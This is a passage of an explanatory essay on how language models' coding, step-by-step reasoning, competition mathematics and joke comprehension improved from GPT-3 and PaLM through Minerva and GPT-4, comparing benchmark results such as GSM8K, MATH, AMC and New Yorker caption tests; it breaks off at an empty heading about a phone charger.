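For ordinary users, the improvement in single attempts mattered more than the contest results. Someone who asks for a function wants one program and often has no tests to pick the right one out of 100. Writing good tests can take as long as writing the function. GPT-3.5's first answer to a HumanEval exercise was wrong about half the time, and GPT-4's about a third of the time.

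The difference between the models grows when a job has several parts. Suppose a program needs five functions of HumanEval difficulty, and success on each is independent. The original Codex would get all five right on the first try 0.2% of the time, GPT-3.5 2.6% and GPT-4 13.5%. GPT-4 would be about five times as likely as GPT-3.5 to get the whole job right, but it would still usually fail.

Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer, reported in its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that by October 2026 models had become very good at following long, detailed specifications. They still often missed requirements that the user had not spelled out. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% when graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept its code.

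## Could models reason step by step before GPT-4?

GPT-3 was unreliable at adding numbers of more than three digits, and it had to give each sum immediately. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question. If the first token it writes is part of the answer, all the work has to fit into that one round of calculation. Writing intermediate results first gives it another round for every token and lets it use what it has already written.

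### Scratchpads and verifiers

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, tested this idea on Google models with up to 137 billion parameters. They trained models to write out their working, which they called a scratchpad, before answering. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model would work out 9 + 7 as 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 as 8, before giving 86. After fine-tuning on sums of up to eight digits, models above a certain size could add with a scratchpad, while models without one failed even at a billion parameters. On longer sums of nine and ten digits, models with a scratchpad improved as they got bigger, while models without one failed completely.

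The largest model also benefited from a scratchpad without fine-tuning. Nye and colleagues gave it four examples and asked it to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it worked out each term first. But the scratchpad did not help when a model had too little training with it. After fine-tuning on only 374 real programming problems, the model correctly predicted what programs would output for 10% of the test problems when it answered directly and 5% when it used a scratchpad.

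Two months earlier, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GSM8K, their collection of grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 problems with solutions that people had written in ordinary language. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote a full solution, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. The full-size GPT-3 solved only about a third with written solutions. From the trend across model sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80%.

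Cobbe and colleagues thought the main difficulty was that a single mistake could ruin a solution, because the model had no way to go back and correct it. So they trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the chance that a finished solution was right. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each practice problem, and the verifier learned from these solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer was correct. For a new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This raised the full-size GPT-3's accuracy to 55%, a gain the researchers compared to making the model 30 times larger. In tests with the smaller model, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then fell, probably because a larger set is more likely to include wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

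### Steps from the prompt alone

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) needed only eight written solutions in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, whereas fine-tuning requires thousands. They used an ordinary few-shot prompt and changed only the example answers, so that each one showed its working.

In one of their problems, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only a numerical answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed its working, the model, with the same parameters, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples were left and that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

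On GSM8K, PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples showed only answers and about 57% when they showed the steps. The higher score beat that of the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier. The method also worked outside mathematics. To judge whether the sentence "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" was plausible, a model could first write that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship is an American football game. PaLM answered 95.4% of such sports questions correctly, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

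Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gain and found that it came from working through the problem in words before answering. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps didn't help, so the gain didn't come only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either, so the steps did more than help the model recall relevant facts. Having the model write only an equation before its answer helped with problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

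Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions from LaMDA, another Google model, that had reached the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and the other two reached the right answer by chance. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually reasoning".

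### Why only large models gained

Writing out reasoning steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. It made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters less accurate, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps that led to wrong answers.

The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM avoided some reasoning errors that the 62-billion version made. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 of the smaller model's errors and found 20 misunderstandings of this kind, 18 missing steps and 7 other errors. The larger model fixed a substantial share of each type.

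Size alone was not enough, however. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, solved only 17.1% of GSM8K with written steps. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports results for two OpenAI Codex models, which it lists at 175 billion parameters each. With the same eight examples, the older model solved 14.6% and the newer one, code-davinci-002, solved 60.1%. OpenAI had improved something other than the number of parameters, probably the training data or the post-training.

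### "Let's think step by step"

Four months after Wei and colleagues published their method, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models did not need the worked solutions. Kojima, Gu and colleagues started the model's answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model continued with its reasoning, and a second prompt asked it for the final answer. This raised the score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model of GPT-3's size, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems.

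The wording mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith:

| Opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| None | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The sentence did not help on every task. On a set of common-sense questions, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model's reasoning sometimes led it to choose more than one answer. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, then chose three of the five options when only one was correct.

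### An ability that came before its discovery

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and the first broad tests of step-by-step prompting came 20 months later. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell had tried the opening in the table's second row on a simple arithmetic problem, but they did not measure its effect across tasks. Anyone with access to a large enough model could have typed the prompt.

GPT-3 had surprised developers before. The 2023 note *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* describes the late discovery of chain of thought alongside a story from Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei recalled that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript.

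It is harder to say how much of the ability the 2020 GPT-3 already had. Kojima and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 also gained from the prompt, and that larger versions gained more. But the older Codex model solved 59.5% of MultiArith and 14.6% of GSM8K, which suggests that the early models could reason in steps only on easier problems. The prompt revealed an ability that nobody had measured, and better training over the next two years made it much stronger.

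Finding the right prompt could also be difficult. When Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write examples that worked, but with a third colleague's examples the model solved the task perfectly. They concluded that an ordinary prompt gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do. A failed test with an ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence that models lacked an ability before GPT-4.

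### Voting on the answer

A model that picks its tokens partly at random will solve the same problem in different ways, as Codex did with programs. Wang and colleagues had each model write 40 solutions, ignored the reasoning, and kept the final answer that came up most often. In symbols, if the answers are a₁ to a₄₀, the method returns the value a that makes

Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

largest, where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if answer i equals a and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the verifier, this needs no extra training, and unlike the best-of-100 scores for Codex, it needs no way of checking which answers are right.

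Voting can succeed even when most of the answers are wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, so 12 of its 40 answers are correct. If the other 28 are spread over many different numbers, with none appearing more than five times, the correct answer wins easily. But if 15 of them contain the same mistake, such as not converting feet to inches, the wrong answer wins.

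Errors of that second kind limit the method. PaLM solved more than half of GSM8K with a single solution per problem. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, voting would have raised its score close to 100%. It reached 74.4% because on many problems it usually made the same mistake or hardly ever found the answer. Weak models gained little from voting. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

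PaLM's results show how much the way of asking mattered when the model stayed the same:

| PaLM, 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Written steps | 43.0% | 56.5% |
| Written steps and voting | 70.1% | 74.4% |

The first column comes from Kojima and colleagues, who replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Someone who tested PaLM by just asking it the questions would have concluded that it could solve one grade-school math problem in eight. It solved seven in ten when the prompt included that sentence and the final answer was the most common one across several attempts.

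### Comparing GPT-4

| System | Method | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | One solution | 33% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | Verifier's choice from 100 solutions | 55% |
| PaLM | Written steps | 56.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | Written steps | 60.1% |
| PaLM | Written steps, vote of 40 | 74.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | Written steps, vote of 40 | 78.0% |
| Best specially trained system before GPT-4 | Training on this kind of problem | 87.3% |
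| GPT-4 | Written steps | 92.0% |

GPT-4 led other general models by more than 30 points when they used written steps alone, and by 14 points or more when they also used voting. It led the best specialized system by less than five points. GPT-4 got 8% of the problems wrong, about a third as many as code-davinci-002 with voting.

GPT-4's pretraining data included part of GSM8K's practice set, so its score is not a pure few-shot result. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this raised the score. The practice problems were a small part of a very large body of text, so they probably helped much less than fine-tuning on the whole set would have, and they are unlikely to explain a 30-point lead. They could easily explain part of the lead over the 87.3% system, although that system had special training too.

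When scores are near 92%, mistakes in the test itself also begin to matter. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors, but one of the three samples they printed has a wrong answer. In that problem, Tina buys 36 sodas for six people. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The official solution counts an extra 3 sodas as drunk and gives 11.

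The forecast that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% soon looked too high. Within a year, code-davinci-002 had come within two points of that score and PaLM within six, both by taking a vote among several solutions. The forecast had assumed that models would still be fine-tuned and give one solution per problem.

### When did written reasoning become productive?

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his November 2026 essay on perplexity that written reasoning became productive with GPT-4. If "productive" means that writing the steps makes answers more accurate, the PaLM results contradict him, and so do results from OpenAI's own models. About a year before GPT-4's release, text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K rose from 15.6% to 48.7% when the eight examples in its prompt included steps.

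Pachocki may have meant that the reasoning became reliable enough to solve long problems, and on that reading he has a good case. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. If a typical problem takes four, and every step has the same independent chance of going wrong, PaLM's score of 56.5% implies that it got about 87% of its steps right, and GPT-4's 92.0% implies about 98%. On a 20-step problem, PaLM would then reach the right answer 6% of the time and GPT-4 66% of the time. These figures are rough, because errors are not really independent, but they show how a moderate gain on short problems can make a model useful on long ones.

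A third possibility is that GPT-4's reasoning was good enough to train on. In 2022 researchers prompted models to write out their steps, a habit the models had picked up from human text. OpenAI now uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, according to its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In what Raschka calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Cobbe and colleagues had also used the correctness of answers as a training signal in 2021, but only to train the verifier.

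This training works only if some of the model's attempts succeed, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A better starting model can therefore learn from harder problems. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4 in OpenAI's loss record, though it came out nearly three years later. He attributes most of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. If he is right, a base model of about GPT-4's quality was good enough to build reasoning models on. PaLM might have been too, at least for problems as hard as GSM8K's, where more than half of its attempts would have earned a reward. Testing this would require giving PaLM and GPT-4 the same reinforcement learning.

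## How good was Minerva at competition mathematics, and did GPT-4 beat it?

The problems in MATH come from school competitions, and most of them need more than a standard classroom method, whereas the word problems in GSM8K need only arithmetic and careful reading. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, the paper that introduced the test, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The best language model in that study solved 6.9% of the test, and Google's Minerva solved 50.3% fifteen months later.

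### Training on text with the formulas left in

Cleaning a web page for use as training data can destroy its formulas, because they are part of the page's code. Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote cleaning software that kept formulas such as E = mc² intact in Minerva's training data. Of their 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, 17.5 billion came from mathematical web pages and 21 billion from 1.2 million papers on the preprint server arXiv.

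Google trained three PaLM models further on this text, using 164 billion tokens for the smallest but only 26 billion, less than one pass through the collection, for the largest. Lewkowycz and colleagues called the largest "highly undertrained", so it might have done better with more training.

For the test, Minerva's prompt contained four solved problems, and the model had to write out a full solution to a fifth. It did all its arithmetic in text, without a calculator. Minerva got more than 80% of ten-digit additions right, whereas GPT-3 got about 10% of five-digit additions right.

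One of its solved problems comes from the 2020 entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The first n natural numbers have a variance of 10, and the first m even numbers have a variance of 16. What is m + n? (Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean.) Minerva began with a formula for each variance:

(n² − 1)/12 = 10 and (m² − 1)/3 = 16.

It rearranged these to get n² = 121 and m² = 49, took the square roots, 11 and 7, and added them to get the correct answer, 18. It recalled the two formulas rather than deriving them, as a well-prepared student would. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that recalled facts of this kind, such as trigonometric identities, were crucial to its solutions.

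### Minerva's scores

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The last column uses majority voting over 64 answers per problem for the largest model and 256 for the other two. The difference in the number of answers matters little, because 64 answers gave 97% of the accuracy that voting could reach on this test.

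Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's newest public language model at the time. It scored 19.1% with one answer per problem, more than twice PaLM's score. So some general models were already improving at competition mathematics without Google's special training.

That training nearly quadrupled the largest model's score on MATH but raised its score on GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems, only from 56.5% to 58.8%. Those problems need little notation and few theorems, so training on a million papers helps less with them.

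To see what a larger model does better, the researchers compared the 8-billion and 62-billion versions on 216 problems where both gave a fairly confident vote and only one was right. The larger was right on 201. The smaller model's errors on those 201 were mostly faulty reasoning (82) and miscalculation (70). For example, when asked to find n in √400 = √81 + √n, it dropped the square roots and solved 400 = 81 + n. The larger model worked out that 20 = 9 + √n, which gives 121.

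Minerva was weaker at university science. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 272 problems from MIT's free online courses, in subjects such as solid-state chemistry, astronomy and differential equations. They kept only problems whose answers a computer could check, which ruled out proofs. The largest Minerva model solved 17.6% with one answer and 30.8% with voting, while PaLM solved 7.1%.

About 270,000 high school students take Poland's national mathematics exam each year. On the May 2022 exam, Minerva's 62-billion-parameter model scored 57% and its 540-billion-parameter model scored 65%. The national average in 2021 was 57%. The comparison with students is loose because the average is from the previous year's exam and the researchers skipped three questions that relied on graphs.

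### Memorized problems and lucky answers

Some MATH problems are on the internet with their solutions, so Minerva might have memorized them. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways, all using the 62-billion-parameter model.

To check whether Minerva had memorized test problems, its developers took the 100 correctly solved problems on which its attempts agreed most, where memorization seemed most likely, and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that Minerva had solved, and it did about as well on the new versions. They then compared its solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of its 256 attempts closely matched the official solution, usually because the solution was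 short. Removing the attempts that resembled official solutions hardly changed the score.

The search covered only the web pages, not the papers or PaLM's original training data. But PaLM scored at most 8.8%, so problems memorized during its original training can't explain much of Minerva's result. Twenty rewritten problems is a small sample, but a model that relied on memorized answers should have failed most of the ones with new numbers.

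Because the grading covered only final answers, the researchers also read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. About 8% of its right answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though the 30% must be based on only a few solutions. If the 8% also holds for the largest model, its score of 50.3% falls to about 46%.

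Lucky answers were more common when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. One problem was to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 numbers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. In one attempt, Minerva wrongly used 25³ and 250³ as the first and last cubes, subtracted their rounded logarithms, added 1, and happened to get the correct count of four cubes.

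The 62-billion-parameter model found the right answer at least once for 84.5% of the problems. After allowing for luck, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that it had properly solved at least 65%. Voting selected the right answer for only 43.4%. As with programs, the model could often produce a correct solution among many wrong ones, but the system had no reliable way to identify it.

### Would a bigger model have been enough?

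In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that bigger models alone would not solve MATH. They trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then fine-tuned them on MATH's practice problems. The model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%. The full-size GPT-3 scored 5.2% with a few-shot prompt and no training on the exercises.

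They then assumed that each tenfold increase in size would add the same number of points. A gain of 1.5 points for a 15-fold increase works out to about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. Getting from 5.4% to 40% would take 27 tenfold increases, or a model with about 10³⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that progress would probably require "new algorithmic advancements".

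PaLM's result supports the claim about size. The same trend line gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%, though the match is partly luck because PaLM had no fine-tuning on MATH. Minerva, with the same number of parameters, scored 41.5 points higher. The extra training accounts for 24.8 of those points and voting for the other 16.7.

Hendrycks and colleagues were less right about what was missing. They wrote that the field would need "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Google trained Minerva in the standard way on better text, had it write out its steps, and chose its most common answer. The last two were new ways of using a model and could be called algorithmic, but they were simple. The 2021 paper contained a strong hint that data was the answer. After training on the exercises, the smallest GPT-2 slightly outscored a version of GPT-3 that had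 130 times as many parameters and had been fine-tuned on MATH without the exercises.

The extrapolation also failed because, more generally, size mattered a great deal once models had been trained on enough mathematics. Among the Minerva models, a 63-fold increase in size raised the one-answer score from 14.1% to 33.6%, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase, more than eight times the 2021 rate. The extrapolated trend did not show this effect because it was fitted to models that could barely do the task, all scoring between 5% and 7%.

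The effect of writing out steps changed in the same way. In 2021, the best GPT-2 model's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote a solution before its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake derailed the rest of the solution. They expected written solutions to help once models became more reliable, and this soon happened.

### GPT-4 on the same test

OpenAI's table of GPT-4's benchmark results leaves out MATH, so GPT-4's scores on it come from outside researchers. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter...* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2023) collects several of them.

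| System | How it produced the answer | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | One answer | 33.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | One answer | 34.1% |
| GPT-4 | One answer | 42.2% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | Most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | One answer, chain-of-thought prompt | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 with code interpreter | One answer, writing and running programs | 69.7% |
| GPT-4 with code interpreter | Checked by program, weighted vote of 16 | 84.3% |

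When each model gave one answer per problem, GPT-4 led Minerva by about nine points, or by 17 with a better prompt that included worked solutions. The larger figure may be fairer, because Minerva's prompt also included worked solutions. With the better prompt, GPT-4 matched Minerva's 64-answer result using one answer per problem, much as it did on programming exercises.

Zhou and colleagues give no score for GPT-4 with voting but without tools. If voting had added 17 points, as it did for Minerva, GPT-4 would have scored between 59% and 67%. Part of GPT-4's strength came from easy topics. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it solved 71% of the algebra problems but only 23% in intermediate algebra and 27% in precalculus. More elaborate prompting did not help much. *Modeling Complex Mathematical Reasoning via Large Language Model based MathAgent* (2023) reports 50.9% for its own scheme built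 on GPT-4.

The code interpreter, which OpenAI added after GPT-4's release, lets the model write a program, run it, read the result and try again. It raised the score by more than 27 points over plain GPT-4, so much of the model's difficulty was with calculation. Minerva had no such tool, so the scores with the interpreter are little help in judging which model was better at reasoning alone.

GPT-4's lead of nine to 17 points is uncertain, partly because OpenAI mixed some of MATH's practice problems into GPT-4's pretraining data, while Google did not train Minerva on them. The practice problems probably helped GPT-4 only a little. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Minerva on them, its score did not rise, although the same fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. A model already trained on a lot of mathematics seems to gain little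 from a few thousand more problems.

Differences between testers are a bigger worry. *MDToC* (2025), which proposes another prompting method, reports 45.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MATH with no examples in the prompt, while Zhou and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 34.1%. The model versions and prompts probably differed, but that gap is wider than the smaller estimate of GPT-4's lead over Minerva. GPT-4 was very likely better when each model gave one answer per problem, but it is hard to say by how much, and its lead was modest for a model that came out nine months later.

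### The AMC exams

GPT-4 did much worse on two 2022 exams from the American Mathematics Competitions, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which are for students up to 10th and 12th grade. Each exam has 25 multiple-choice questions with five options, and a right answer earns six of the 150 possible points.

| Model | AMC 10 | AMC 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 right (36 points) | 5 right (30 points) |
| GPT-4, text only | 6 right (36 points) | 8 right (48 points) |
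| GPT-4, with images | 5 right (30 points) | 10 right (60 points) |
| Random guessing, on average | 5 right (30 points) | 5 right (30 points) |

On the AMC 10, GPT-4 with images scored below GPT-3.5 and no better than random guessing. The real exam gives 1.5 points for each question left blank, so a blank paper would score 37.5 points, more than either model.

The two models' AMC 10 scores differ by a single question, which is too little to show that either is better. A guesser's score typically varies by about two questions between attempts. GPT-4's base model got seven right on the AMC 10 and five on the AMC 12, which also suggests that these scores vary a lot. The AMC 12 result with images is better evidence of ability, since a guesser would get ten or more right only about 2% of the time. OpenAI estimated that this score placed GPT-4 between the 45th and 66th percentiles of contestants,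 based on 2021 results because the 2022 figures were not yet out. GPT-3.5 was between the 4th and 8th.

It is odd that GPT-4 solved 42% of MATH, which draws on these same competitions, but did so badly on a new AMC exam. MATH has many easier problems, some from exams for younger students, which may fully explain the gap. Contamination is also possible, because MATH's problems had been online for years before GPT-4's training and the 2022 AMC exams had not. OpenAI's check for overlapping text flagged one question on each AMC exam, and GPT-4 got both wrong.

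Google never published AMC scores for Minerva, so these exams can't settle which model was better. They do show that GPT-4, despite its headline exam results, could not reliably solve new competition problems when it was released in March 2023.

### Since GPT-4

Later models in the GPT-4 family improved quickly on MATH. *MDToC* reports that, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.6% and GPT-4o scored 81.5%, though by then the test's questions had been public for years. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some open research problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

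## What did PaLM's joke explanations show?

When Google announced PaLM in April 2022, reporters noticed its ability to explain jokes. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) and The Decoder's *Google PaLM* both mentioned it in their headlines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, later told the journalist Ben Lazarus that this ability "shocked" him.

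PaLM is the general model Google used to make Minerva. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that, with few-shot prompts, PaLM beat earlier large models, including GPT-3, on 28 of 29 English-language tests. They presented the joke explanations as evidence that PaLM could combine logical inference, knowledge of the world and understanding of language. Explaining a joke usually requires supplying something the joke leaves unsaid.

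### How Google ran the demonstration

In the PaLM paper, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) used a few-shot prompt containing two old jokes with explanations, followed by a new joke, which PaLM then explained. One of the old jokes advised borrowing money from pessimists because they won't expect to get it back. The researchers wrote the new jokes themselves, so PaLM could not have memorized explanations of them. They acknowledged, in a passage that The Next Web quotes, that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations.

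In one joke, the speaker says that they and their girlfriend are a good match. The speaker gets excited at the smell of food and becomes alert when the doorbell rings, and the girlfriend is ecstatic to see someone she saw five hours ago. PaLM explained that the joke is about dogs, which get excited about food and doorbells and greet people as the girlfriend does.

The joke is ostensibly about a couple and never mentions the word "dog", so PaLM had to connect three habits to one animal. The two examples in the prompt showed it what an explanation looks like but contained nothing about dogs, so its knowledge of them came from pretraining. PaLM's explanation left out the last step, that the humor comes from people behaving like pets.

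OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model of GPT-3's size, did worse with the same prompt. It treated the dog joke as two jokes about couples with opposite personalities, one couple being a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist probably came from the example in the prompt about borrowing money. The model sensibly explained a joke about procrastination but missed a pun and a joke that deliberately has no punch line, both of which PaLM recognized. The comparison favors PaLM because Google chose the jokes.

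The paper printed about half a dozen of these explanations, and the announcement added one for a joke that plays on "pod", which means both a group of whales and a cluster of Google's AI chips. The researchers wrote the example prompt before testing and did not change it afterwards. PaLM always picked the most likely next token, so it produced only one explanation per joke and the researchers could not choose the best of several. But they did not report how many jokes they tried, so nobody outside Google can calculate how often PaLM failed.

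One of the printed explanations contains an error. The joke is a pun on "no good deed goes unpunished". It replaces "deed" with "seed", and a "good seed" is a random starting number that happens to make a neural network perform well. PaLM identified the pun but described a good seed as one that produces a good random number generator.

The language researcher Sebastian Ruder wrote in his newsletter, *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* (2022), that he had not expected current models to be able to explain jokes. He also called the evidence anecdotal and asked for better benchmarks. PaLM's explanations of a few original jokes are enough to show that it had the ability, so explaining jokes was not a new kind of ability when GPT-4 arrived a year later, but they can't show how often PaLM would succeed on a joke that somebody else picked.

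### PaLM against the average person

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) introduced BIG-bench, a broader benchmark designed around tasks that researchers believed language models could not yet do. PaLM could do some of them, such as telling cause from effect and guessing a film from a row of emoji.

Narang and Chowdhery averaged PaLM's scores over 58 of the tasks. With five examples in each prompt, the largest PaLM scored higher than the average for people who attempted the same tasks. The average score rose steadily with model size, with no sign of leveling off.

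PaLM scored higher than the average person overall, but that does not mean it beat people at every task. A model that scores 95 on half the tasks and 15 on the other half has a higher average than a person who scores 50 on all of them. The average person is also a modest standard for tasks that need special knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues also had a team of experts do every task. On BIG-bench's scale, where 0 is poor and 100 is very good, experts should score close to 100, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). The best models in the original BIG-bench study averaged less than 20. That study covered more tasks than Google's comparison, so its result does not contradict PaLM's win over the average person.

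*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* also reports that GPT-4 later matched or beat people on 17 of 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench. This is weak evidence of progress since PaLM, because GPT-4's training data contained parts of BIG-bench.

### The New Yorker test

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Editors choose three finalists and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) used 14 years of these contests to test whether models understand jokes. In one cartoon the coffee mugs are enormous, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, a reader has to notice the size of the mugs and realize that so much coffee would need a cow's worth of milk.

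In the matching task, a model chooses which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. The four wrong captions are finalists from other weeks, so they are good jokes written for different cartoons. In the ranking task, the model sees two captions for the same cartoon and picks the one people rated higher. In the explaining task, it writes a few sentences on why the winning caption is funny.

OpenAI's models read people's descriptions of the cartoons, including a note on what was unusual about the scene, instead of seeing the cartoons themselves. The people who took the test for comparison saw only the cartoons, so the models started with much of the interpretation already done. The GPT-3 version was text-davinci-002, the model that misread the joke about dogs. Hessel and colleagues did not test PaLM.

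| | Matching | Ranking, by readers' ratings | Ranking, by editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3, five examples | 57.2% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 75.1% | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 63.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

GPT-4 matched the wrong caption to a cartoon 16% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for people. Its lead over GPT-3 was much smaller when GPT-3 had been fine-tuned on other cartoons from the contest. Given only a few examples, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were barely better than chance at telling a good caption from a weaker one.

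The last column is weak evidence that a model understands the joke. A smaller model given only the captions predicted the editors' choices 64.5% of the time, as well as people did. The human scores are also rough, because they come from three people, two of them members of the research team.

For the explaining task, a member of the team wrote explanations as if for a friend who hadn't got the joke. Three paid judges compared each one with a model's version, without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. Judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's 93% of the time. They preferred the human explanations to GPT-4's 68% of the time, where about 50% would have meant the two were equally good. In an earlier round, they had preferred the human explanations to a fine-tuned GPT-3's 88% of the time.

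When all three judges preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture, but the joke is that the cave is. GPT-4 was given a written description of the cartoon, so the mistake did not come from misreading the image.

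These results limit what we can conclude from PaLM's demonstration. PaLM may well have been better at jokes than text-davinci-002, but New Yorker captions are subtler than most of the jokes Google wrote, and even GPT-4 was clearly worse than people at the caption tasks. GPT-4 did much better than the GPT-3 models across these tasks, but the improvement was one of degree, since those models could already pick the right caption far more often than chance.

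### GPT-4 and the phone charger

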